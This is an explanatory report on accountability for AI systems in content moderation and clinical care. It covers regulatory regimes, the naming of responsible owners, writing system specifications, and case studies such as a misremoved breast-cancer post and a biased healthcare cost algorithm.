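# Accountability requirements for AI in content moderation and clinical care

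## What accountability means when AI moderates content or assists in care

Online platforms and hospitals both use artificial intelligence to make or shape decisions about individual people. Platforms use software to find posts and accounts that break their rules, and they remove or suspend some of them before a person has looked. Hospitals run software on patient records, scans and recorded conversations to warn staff of danger, sort waiting patients, draft notes or suggest treatment. In both settings, the software makes mistakes that affect people. Accountability requirements are the arrangements an organisation makes in advance so that a person can explain such a mistake, correct it and answer for it. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the vendor is the one that built it. A large platform is often both.

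### How the two kinds of system work

Machines now make most content moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board, a body of 21 human rights experts that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Moderation starts from a written rule, such as a ban on nudity. A classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) or, more recently, a large language model scores a post or an account for how likely it is to break the rule. If the score is above a threshold the platform has chosen, the system flags the case or acts on it. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes three possible results: the post stays up, comes down, or goes to a human reviewer. Some cruder tools flag any post that contains certain words. A removal can also count against the account, and enough violations restrict or disable it. The user may then appeal.

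In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image to raise awareness of breast cancer, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical and educational purposes, and the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese, but a classifier that Meta had trained to find nudity removed the post. After the Board took up the case, Meta changed its detection to give weight to such text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 more pieces of content to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The Board does not report how many of those the reviewers left up. Meta's systems have also made the opposite error. They left up a Polish post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, because its author had coded the message as a remark about curtains.

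When software is used in care, a clinician usually reviews its output before acting on it. An early-warning system computes a score from vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A triage tool reorders a list, such as scans awaiting a radiologist. A documentation tool records a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign, and a decision-support tool proposes a diagnosis, a dose or a treatment. The clinician's review protects patients less than it seems to, although hospitals rely on it when they argue that a system is safe. A patient whom the software puts at the bottom of the list gets no clinician's judgement until the list reaches them, and nobody reviews an alert that never fired.

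Precision and recall measure how well such systems perform. Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system flags 50 patients, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15 out of 50, or 30%; clinicians call this positive predictive value. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%; clinicians call this sensitivity. If the hospital lowers the threshold for flagging a patient, the system will catch more of the 20 but also flag more patients without sepsis. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which kind of mistake will be more common and who will bear the consequences.

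Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything the system looks at, which here is 2%. Suppose the same system were used on a ward where only 4 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. If it still caught three quarters of the true cases and wrongly flagged one in 28 patients without sepsis, it would produce 3 correct flags and about 36 wrong ones for every 1,000 patients. Its precision would fall from 30% to about 8% with no change to the software. A single precision figure from a vendor therefore reflects the population it was measured on as well as the product.

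### What it means to answer for a decision

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a superior, a professional tribunal or even a journalist, but it must be a specific person or body. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the power to block or amend the decision also counts as one. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still obtain redress because parliament can put pressure on the minister.

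Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. On his definition, a deployer's product team that shows a monthly dashboard to a committee is not being held to account if the committee can neither demand a change nor take the matter to anyone who can.

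Software cannot be the accountable actor, because even if it prints a reason beside a score, nobody can discipline, fine or embarrass it. The actor has to be the deployer or people within it, but outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". With an AI system, the contributors include the vendor, the person who wrote the rule, the person who set the threshold and the reviewer or clinician at the end of the process. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) apply Bovens to medicine and argue for joint accountability, partly to prevent scapegoating. They make a reasonable case, citing the argument that a clinician cannot answer fully for a decision that rests on an opaque model, because answering requires control over the decision and awareness of its consequences.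 But when accountability is shared, each party can blame the next. Having one named owner for the system, alongside the clinician's existing duty, looks safer.

People often use "accountable" to mean accurate, but a system can be one without the other. Bagave and colleagues found technical work that tries to measure accountability as reliability, stability or replicability. Those are good properties, but even a very accurate classifier will remove some posts wrongly. The owner of the breast cancer post gained nothing from the classifier's average performance, but was helped by a body that could question Meta and overturn the result. A mediocre system with a working forum around it can therefore be more accountable than an excellent one that nobody answers for.

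Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It determines who must pay compensation or be punished under a legal rule, and it is one consequence among several. A company can pay a settlement without explaining anything, and a hospital that has broken no law may still owe a family an account of what happened. Liability rules for AI are also changing in Europe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) recounts that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It gives claimants disclosure rights and some presumptions in their favour.

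Transparency is the substitute for accountability that deployers offer most often, but Bovens considers it only a prerequisite, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Explainable AI, the set of techniques that show which inputs drove a score, is also insufficient on its own. Bagave and colleagues treat these techniques as a tool for communication between the parties, useful only when someone is there to ask questions and the other party has to answer them.

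From this definition, and from the ways in which deployments go wrong, follows a working list of requirements:

- Named people: an accountable owner, identified by name, must explain and correct the system's conduct and has the authority to stop it.
- Specification: a written statement sets out what the system decides, on which inputs, with what action, and what it must not do.
- Validation scope: the deployer documents the people, places, languages, content types, software version and workflow for which tests have established performance.
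- Override: someone inside the organisation can reject, change or halt the system's output.
- Appeal: the person whom a decision affects can challenge it.
- Audit trail: records from the time of the decision let an outsider reconstruct it later.
- Monitoring: the deployer keeps measuring the system's performance after launch.
- Stop rules: before launch, the deployer fixes measured limits at which it will pause or withdraw the system.

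Bovens would class override and stop rules as control but not accountability, because accountability looks back at conduct, while control also includes directing it in advance. These rules still belong on the list, because an owner who must answer for a system but cannot halt it would be the first person blamed for failures she had no power to stop.

### Where the two settings differ

Content moderation and clinical care differ most obviously in volume. A large platform makes far more decisions than people could review, so it has to rely on samples, human review of selected cases and appeals. A hospital can assign a clinician to nearly every output, but it has difficulty ensuring that the clinician really checks. Speed makes the platform's problem worse. The Oversight Board warns that automated enforcement can accumulate violations and disable an account so quickly that its holder may not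 yet have contested the first one. Clinical alerts also arrive fast, but each one normally waits for a person to act.

Reversing a moderation decision may not undo the harm, even though it seems easier to reverse than a clinical one. A platform can restore a post in seconds, whereas nobody can take back a drug that a patient has already received. But a post about a vote is no longer useful if it is restored the day after, and a person locked out of an account for a month may have lost customers or contact with relatives. Some moderation decisions also carry an accusation, which restoring the account does not retract.

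The two settings also differ in whom errors harm. In clinical care, missed cases and false alarms both harm patients. A patient whose condition is missed goes untreated, while a patient who is wrongly flagged undergoes unnecessary tests or treatment. Frequent false alarms also leave staff less attentive to other patients. In moderation, the two kinds of error harm people with opposed interests. Wrongly removing a post harms the person who posted it, who can complain. Wrongly leaving a post up harms its targets, who may not have an account on the platform or know that a decision was made. Appeals therefore overrepresent wrongful removals among a platform's mistakes.

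Clinicians are also accountable through professional duty. Bagave and colleagues describe the accountability mechanisms of conventional health care as well established and mature. Bovens uses medicine as his example of individual accountability, in which a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish, after an error, how far the physician's own performance met professional standards. Content moderators have no licence to lose and face no such tribunal. Care's advantage is smaller than it appears, however, because the tribunal can judge the doctor who followed an AI system's advice but ordinarily not the analyst who chose the system's threshold or the manager who bought it.

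### Which rules bind whom, and from when

| Regime | Whom it binds | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries that serve users in the EU, with extra duties for platforms above 45 million monthly EU users | Largest platforms from August 2023, others from 17 February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers of AI for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
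| EU AI Act, AI in products under Annex I | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content, if they have links to the UK | Illegal-content duties from 17 March 2025, child-safety duties from 25 July 2025 |
| NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | In England, makers of health IT (the first) and the health organisations that deploy it (the second) | Predate the current wave of AI tools |
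| US medical device rules | Chiefly manufacturers; a 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software | Predate the current wave of AI tools |
| Voluntary US hospital certification | Only hospitals that opt in | Joint Commission guidance, with certification to follow, from September 2025 |

The AI Act needs the most care because, on present evidence, its high-risk duties do not cover content moderation, though a drafter may assume they do. One of the Act's two routes into the high-risk class is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and elections. The European Commission, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls that list exhaustive, and moderation is not on it. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence votes, but the Commission excludes general recommender systems that sway political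 opinion only incidentally. For AI inside very large platforms, it refers to the Digital Services Act instead. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so the final wording could change, and a moderation tool that also performs a listed function, such as emotion recognition, would need its own analysis. Adding a human reviewer does not affect whether a use is on the list, because the Commission looks to the system's intended purpose.

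The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law, and most high-risk clinical AI will qualify this way. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. Not all healthcare AI is high-risk, though Bagave and colleagues write as if it were. A tool that only drafts notes, for instance, may not be a medical device. Emergency triage systems fall under Annex III, so the earlier date applies to them.

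Both dates come from the European Parliament and Council's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market before its date must meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged older product for years without the AI Act's high-risk duties applying to it.

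Moderation law mostly binds the deployer, since the platform is the regulated party. Medical device law mainly binds the manufacturer. DCB0160 is the only health regime in the table already in force that applies directly to the organisation using the system. Where it doesn't apply, a hospital that does only what device law requires may have very few accountability measures in place.

### Plan A, an invented case

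Plan A is a hypothetical deployment plan in which a platform wants a model to suspend accounts for child sexual exploitation. The model would scan 100 million accounts a month, of which 10,000 violate the rule, a base rate of one in 10,000. The number of violating accounts is given here, though a real platform could only estimate it.

The case for automation is strong, because no workforce could examine 100 million accounts a month and an offender can reach children for as long as he keeps an account. But a false suspension is also unusually harmful. The platform would be treating an innocent person as a suspected child abuser, and if it also reports the account to the authorities, they may suspect that person too.

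The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act already apply to a platform that serves users in the EU and the UK, but the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't. Annex III covers law enforcement, including private firms acting "on behalf of" an authority. However, the Commission's draft ties that phrase to work an authority has outsourced, and a platform enforcing its own rules isn't doing outsourced work.

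So far Plan A consists of a purpose and two numbers. It has no owner, no threshold and no guidance on how the model should handle a parent's bath-time photograph or a survivor's description of her own abuse. The platform has not decided whether a person reviews the case before a suspension takes effect, or what happens when the account holder says the model is wrong.

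## Naming the people who answer for the system

Suppose the drafter of Plan A, the invented plan to suspend accounts for child sexual exploitation, fills the gap in ownership by writing, "The Trust and Safety department owns the model." A month after launch, the platform suspends a swimming coach over photographs of his team at a competition. The policy staff had written a sensible rule, contractors had labelled the training examples, data scientists had trained the model on them, and an operations manager had set the threshold. In this version of the plan, a reviewer also looked at the case for less than a minute and agreed with the score. Each of these people can truthfully describe their own part, but none can tell the coach why the company treated him as an abuser or change the system to prevent the same mistake.

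Thompson (1980), writing about government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands, a name Bovens later used. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted freely and knowingly. By that standard, Plan A's operations manager is more responsible than the reviewer, provided he knew what his threshold would do to innocent users.

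Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning and selling software while disclaiming liability for it. Thirty years later, a platform could still answer the coach with any of the four.

When nobody has assigned responsibility in advance, it often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of a human operator who had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for missing a valve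 that had stuck open. The light on their panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. Elish works from a handful of famous accidents and the press coverage of them, which is enough to show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

Hospitals may be setting up the same arrangement for their own staff. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo a needless biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon argues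 that this effectively makes doctors, who are already short of time, the final guarantors of the systems' safety. England's patient safety commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, told The BMJ that the question of legal liability was still open (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

### Four roles to fill

A deployment plan can prevent much of this by putting names to four roles before launch. The job titles below are examples.

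| Role | Answers for | Hospital sepsis alert | Plan A (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive owner | Whether the system runs at all, and with what money and staff | Medical director | Vice-president for child safety |
| Clinical or policy owner | What counts as a correct result, and which errors to risk | Consultant who leads on sepsis | Head of child-safety policy |
| Technical owner | Which version runs, with which settings, and how to switch it off | Clinical systems manager | Engineering lead for the model |
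| Reviewer of single cases | The decision in one case, on the evidence available at the time | Nurse or doctor who receives the alert | Specialist reviewer on shift |

The executive owner is accountable for the system, and the other three owners answer to her for their parts. The threshold looks like a technical setting, so engineers will set it if nobody else does. The clinical or policy owner should choose the threshold and sign any change to it, and the technical owner should refuse to make unsigned changes.

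The plan should list people by name, with contact details and a deputy for each, because a job title can stay in a document for months after its holder has left. A rota is enough for reviewers if the deployer can later find out who decided a given case. In a small clinic one doctor may have to fill two roles, but an executive owner who also reviews cases will end up investigating her own decisions.

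### Four tests of an owner

Naming an owner for an AI system is little evidence of accountability. If an organisation appoints someone who fails Thompson's criteria, that person is there to take the blame for failures they had little control over. An accountable owner understands the system, can stop it, has enough time and staff for the work, and answers to a named body.

The owner should know the system well enough to explain, without an engineer's help, what it decides, where its threshold is set, which errors are most common and who suffers from them. She doesn't need to be able to build it. A plan's reviewer can test her knowledge in ten minutes by asking her these questions.

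The person who answers for the system must be able to stop it without anyone else's approval, including at weekends. If they need approval from a sales director whose targets depend on the product, or from a vendor's support desk that is closed until Monday, they can only request a halt. The simplest check is a drill in which they give the order and someone times how long the system takes to stop.

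An organisation can easily promise an owner time and staff and later take them away. Meta has cut its moderation teams, and an owner who loses her reviewers in such cuts still holds the title but lacks the means to do the job. Time is also a concern when the role is outsourced. Safehand's *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?*, a consultancy's page about its own service, offers hospitals and vendors an outside clinician to fill the safety post that NHS standards require, and the firm reports that it represents over 160 organisations. Such a clinician may bring more expertise than a small hospital could hire, but the hospital should ask how many hours its own system will get.

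The named person can answer to a board committee or a regulator, but she shouldn't chair it. Bovens's definition of accountability implies that this body must be able to question her and demand changes. Plan A might name the safety committee of the platform's board and require the vice-president to appear before it on a fixed date each quarter.

The Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken has appointed "AI radiologists", doctors with specific expertise in the AI system it uses in clinical practice, according to *Roles and responsibilities*, guidance from the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet). Their role is closest to that of the clinical owner. A radiologist who doubts an output can take it to a colleague who reads scans and also knows how the system tends to fail, whereas an engineer would know the system but not how to read scans, and a medical director would probably lack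 both kinds of expertise.

Helsedirektoratet wants the person who oversees a high-risk system to have competence, support and authority, which match three of the four tests (knowledge, resources and the power to stop). It places overall responsibility with a system owner and the organisation's management instead. That seems right, because a radiologist can recognise that a system has started to miss fractures but doesn't control the budget that would pay for reading the films without it. The guidance doesn't specify how many hours the AI radiologists get or whether one of them could suspend the system alone. A hospital that copies the idea should put both in writing.

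Owners also leave, often at bad moments, and a plan that names only the current owner will fail when she resigns. The departing owner should write a handover note that covers open incidents, the current version and settings, changes the vendor has announced, and any requests for staff or money that her superiors refused. Her successor should then pass the knowledge test in front of the oversight body before both sign and date the transfer. The technical owner transfers the access rights, including the power to halt the system, and tells reviewers and the vendor whom to call. The deputy is in charge until the transfer is complete. If there is no deputy, a moderation model like Plan A's should stop making suspensions on its own. Switching off a sepsis alert is also dangerous, so the hospital's chief executive should act as its owner until the hospital fills the post.

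### Person or committee, deployer or vendor

Many organisations would rather appoint a committee than name one person, but a committee works better when it asks the questions and a single owner has to answer them. A committee is useful because no single person understands medicine, software, privacy law and the patients' point of view equally well. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the main US hospital accreditor, lists clinical, operational, IT, compliance, privacy and safety staff for the governance group, and representatives of the populations affected. The board should receive regular updates. Helsedirektoratet also recommends an interdisciplinary group for larger organisations. However, a committee that meets monthly can't halt a system on a Saturday night, and after a failure each member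 can point out that the others agreed.

The choice between deployer and vendor is harder because the vendor usually knows far more about the model, but the executive owner has to work for the deployer. The deployer chooses the threshold, the ward or market, the staffing and what happens after a flag. The affected person also has a relationship with the deployer and has probably never heard of the vendor. In the United States there may be little alternative. *AI Governance*, advice from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, warns that the lack of consistent federal regulation leaves clinicians, IT teams and health-system leaders primarily responsible for judging what is safe.

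A deployer can also legally become the manufacturer without meaning to. Helsedirektoratet warns that a hospital that significantly changes a system, or uses it outside the supplier's instructions, takes on the manufacturer's obligations under EU medical device law and the AI Act. HIQA, Ireland's health and social care quality authority, adds in its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a hospital that develops its own medical device software must meet a provider's duties. The technical owner should know which changes would trigger these obligations before she adjusts the system.

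Deployers need the vendor's knowledge and have to secure it by contract. English hospitals have learned how much depends on the wording. DCB0129 obliges a manufacturer to "make available" its safety case, the document that sets out why the product is safe enough to use. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) reports that many manufacturers email every new version to their customers, while with others a hospital trust may struggle even to find out that a new release is coming. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, is more demanding about content: a supplier has to hand over a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each danger from its discovery onwards. A contract with a vendor should settle at least the following:

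- which person at the vendor answers the owner's questions, how quickly, and who stands in for them
- that the vendor sends its safety documents unprompted, with every release
- how much notice the vendor gives before it changes the model, and whether the deployer may refuse the change
- that the deployer may pause the system at once without paying a penalty
- what information the vendor must supply so that the deployer can explain a single decision, even where the vendor regards it as a trade secret
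- which settings the deployer may change without taking on the manufacturer's duties
- who investigates an incident, and who reports it to the regulator
- who pays compensation, in a clause separate from the vendor's duty to explain

A deployer that can't get a contract clause allowing it to pause the system should look for another vendor, because without that clause no one on its staff has the authority to stop the system.

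Front-line users keep some responsibility whatever the plan says. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at a workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, compared AI-drafted notes with dictation. The doctor who signs a dictated note has always had to check what the typist wrote. The comparison holds for a single note that the doctor has time to read, but not for a tool that drops every third mention of an allergy across a whole hospital. The doctor is responsible for what she signs, while the executive owner is responsible for a system that produces more errors than a busy doctor can catch.

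### Legal duties to name someone

Several rules already require an organisation to name a person, or will soon.

| Rule | Whom the organisation must name | Standing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A clinical safety officer, at the manufacturer and at the deployer | Registered professional who signs off the safety work | Health bodies in England must "have regard to" them |
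| Ofcom's illegal-content codes, under the UK Online Safety Act | An individual accountable for the illegal-content, reporting and complaints duties | Explains and justifies decisions to the most senior governance body | Since March 2025; a service may comply by other means |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | A head of compliance | Independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body | Very large platforms and search engines, since August 2023 |
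| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | The people who oversee a high-risk system | Competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use |
| ANSI/HSI 2800:2025 | The chief executive, with the board overseeing | Accountable for AI governance across the organisation | Voluntary US standard |

For content moderation, neither duty in force gives a particular model an owner. Ofcom's accountable individual answers for a whole set of duties, and on a big service she may never have heard of the classifier that suspended the coach. Article 41 goes further by requiring the compliance function to be independent of the platform's operations. The head of compliance therefore can't also be Plan A's executive owner, since she would be supervising her own work. A platform could satisfy both duties and still have nobody who can explain its suspension model. Article 26(2)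 would come closer because it assigns people with authority to each system, but it covers only high-risk uses, and moderation probably isn't one.

Clinical safety officers have a longer history. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and counts thousands of officers trained since. An officer reviews the risks of a digital system, makes sure that someone has dealt with them before launch, and gives clinical sign-off. Practitioners disagree about whether the officer is accountable for clinical safety. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* says the officer is not personally accountable, because accountability always sits with top management. Dave Sherwood, who holds the post at the software vendor Doc-works, writes that the officer is accountable. Safehand's reading is safer to plan by, since an officer who signs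 documents but controls neither the budget nor the off switch would fail two of the four tests. A hospital should settle the point in writing so that the officer knows the answer before any accident.

The standards are also weaker in law than their wording suggests. Parliament has strengthened the underlying duty from "have regard to" to "must comply" from July 2025, and since February 2026 it has been possible to bind IT suppliers as well. NHS England explains that the current versions, from 2018, still carry the older, softer duty, and that future revisions are likely to use the new powers. Its focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a critical gap. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether to keep the officer's post, whether to define it further,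 whether people who aren't registered professionals could hold it, and whether officers need protected time and support from senior leaders. It also asked whether the standards should cover organisational accountability for risks that pass from one system to another. A hospital that writes a plan now should give its officer protected time without waiting for the revision.

Voluntary documents vary in how specifically they identify the people responsible. HSI's *Healthcare Organization Management* (2025), the US standard in the table, promises "clear guidelines for leadership accountability" from procurement to monitoring. The Healthcare Standards Institute (2026), which wrote the standard, announced that it calls for board oversight and makes the chief executive accountable, and that leaders should hold vendors to the same standard. The institute also wants vendors to obtain its certification,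 so it has an interest in what it recommends. It makes sense to hold a chief executive ultimately accountable, but she would fail the knowledge test for most of her hospital's systems.

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, leaves more room for vagueness about who is responsible. Its six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* says the guideline offers far more practical advice than the World Health Organization's guidance because it includes 30 recommended practices under the principles. But accountability is not one of the six, so a hospital could write an AI policy with a section on each principle and still not name anyone responsible. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review that draws on the guideline,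 says hospitals should identify everyone involved in decisions at critical clinical points.

### Does the named person become a scapegoat?

A company that names an owner for a system can dismiss that person after a scandal and promise to learn, without changing the threshold. Bagave and colleagues favour joint accountability partly for this reason, and participants in the Professional Standards Authority's workshop leaned the same way. Smith and colleagues report support for shared accountability and a culture of learning, so that front-line staff aren't solely responsible for risks in the system. The workshop's 38 participants were mostly service users and regulators, and none were professionals who use AI, so the workshop is weak evidence of what those professionals would accept.

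The objection holds when the named owner fails the four tests. If she has no power to halt the system and no staff to watch it, naming her is worse than naming nobody, because the company can then falsely say she was in control. The objection is much weaker when the owner passes the tests, because someone will be blamed even if no owner is named. On Elish's account, that tends to be the reviewer or the nurse, who had less control and is less able to defend herself. This case for naming an owner rests on reasoning and the history of accidents. Comparing similar deployments with and without named owners would provide better evidence.

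The law already protects named people in some ways. Under Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can't remove its head of compliance without the prior approval of the management body, so a line manager can't dismiss her alone. When Ofcom demands information from a company under the UK's Online Safety Act, it can require the company to name a senior manager. That manager can face prosecution if the company withholds the information or lies, but only if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

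A deployer can apply the same principle by recording what the owner asked for. Suppose Plan A's vice-president wants specialist reviewers at night, and the finance director refuses. The vice-president takes the request to the board's safety committee, which must pay for the reviewers, stop night-time suspensions, or accept the risk in its own name and minute the decision. If the model then suspends the coach at three in the morning and nobody reviews his case until Monday, the minutes will show who chose to run the system without night reviewers.

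## Writing down what the system may decide

Even with those minutes, the vice-president can't tell the swimming coach whether Plan A's model did what the platform wanted, because nobody has written down what the platform wanted. "Suspend accounts for child sexual exploitation" states a purpose, but an engineer, a labelling contractor and a reviewer could each read it differently and all believe they had followed it. A specification settles which reading is correct before launch and gives the safety committee a standard for checking the system's conduct.

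### The parts of a specification

A usable specification has eight parts, which a hospital's sepsis alert can illustrate:

- Decision: what the system settles and what it leaves to people. An alert that tells a nurse to examine a patient does a different job from one that orders antibiotics.
- Inputs: the data the system may use and the data it may not. If the score rises because a doctor has already ordered a test for infection, the system is partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.
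- Label: the fact that makes an output correct. A billing code, a published clinical definition and the later judgement of two doctors will each pick out somewhat different patients as having sepsis.
- Actions: what happens at each threshold, and for how long.
- Cost of errors: how many false alarms the deployer will accept to avoid one missed case.
- Excluded cases: the people or content on which the system must not act alone, such as children if the vendor tested only adults.
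- Uncertainty: what happens when data are missing, the case is unfamiliar or the software fails.
- Changes: who may alter the text, and what they must test first.

Every threshold implies a figure for how much harm to innocent people the organisation will accept, though a drafter may prefer not to write it down. Let p be the probability that a case is true, F the harm of acting on a false case, and M the harm of failing to act on a true one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + M). If a platform considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as leaving an offender active until a reviewer arrives, it should suspend without review only above 90%. An engineer who sets the threshold at 50% treats the two harms as equal, intentionally or not. The formula assumes that the score is calibrated, so that about 90% of the accounts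 scoring 90% break the rule.

### An accurate model with the wrong target

A mistake in the label is especially hard to notice, because every later test of the system treats the label as the correct answer. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the large academic hospital they studied, the programme automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and primary care doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

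The programme was meant to help people with complex health needs, but the developer had built the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, which it did well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so a test of the cost predictions would have found almost no bias. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year, which the researchers attribute to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Banning race as an input would not have changed these results, because the algorithm did not use it.

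To measure how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a version without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer first confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a simple repair, which kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

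A buyer would not have identified the better label from accuracy figures. The researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted, and all of them performed reasonably well on one another's targets. Yet the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% Black under the one that predicted chronic conditions.

Human review didn't fix the problem either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%. A doctor who considers one patient at a time is unlikely to notice who is missing from the list.

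In Plan A, past suspensions are a similarly tempting but unreliable substitute for the truth. They are plentiful and free to collect, but they record only what earlier reviewers and classifiers decided. A model trained on them would repeat their mistakes, and tests based on the same records would not reveal those mistakes.

### A specification for Plan A

The head of child-safety policy might sign the following text.

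| Part | Plan A specification, version 1.0 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to suspend an account temporarily while a specialist reviews it. The model may not ban anyone permanently or report anyone to the authorities. |
| Inputs | Posts, images and messages that the platform may lawfully scan, and user reports. Not religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. |
| Label | Two specialists, working separately, agree that the account holder shared or sought sexual material involving a child, or tried to groom one. Past suspensions don't count as proof. |
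| Actions | At a probability of 90% or more, suspend at once; a specialist decides within four hours. From 1% to 90%, a specialist reviews the account while it stays active. Below 1%, do nothing. |
| Cost of errors | One wrongful suspension is as bad as leaving nine offenders active until review. One missed offender is as bad as 99 unnecessary reviews. |
| Excluded cases | Family and sports photographs, medical images, news reports, and survivors' accounts of their own abuse. The model may refer these to a specialist but may not suspend. |
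| Uncertainty | If nobody has tested the model in the account's language, or no specialist is on shift, refer and don't suspend. If four hours pass without a decision, restore the account but block its messages to minors. |
| Changes | The head of policy signs every change. The engineering lead gives it a version number and reruns the test cases before installing it. |

The platform also has to hire enough reviewers to support the ratio of 99 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, every hundred accounts above the 1% line contain at least one real offender on average, so the 10,000 violating accounts could produce up to a million reviews a month, though probably far fewer. If the platform can pay for only 50,000 reviews and needs more, the head of policy has to sign a new version, visible to the safety committee, that accepts more missed offenders.

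The exclusions are hard to apply because the model has to recognise a family photograph before it can apply one, and an offender may disguise abuse as sport or medicine. The text therefore requires a specialist to review these cases instead of exempting them. Under this version, the coach's competition photographs should have led to a review, not a suspension. If the model suspended him anyway, both he and the platform could identify the clause it broke.

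### A ban under unclear rules

Meta's rules on account bans are long but still leave important parts of the specification open. In June 2026, the Oversight Board reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025, and it asked the Board to examine the decision.

Meta submitted five posts. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third called her a "whore" and claimed without evidence that she had engaged in sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians. The fifth showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

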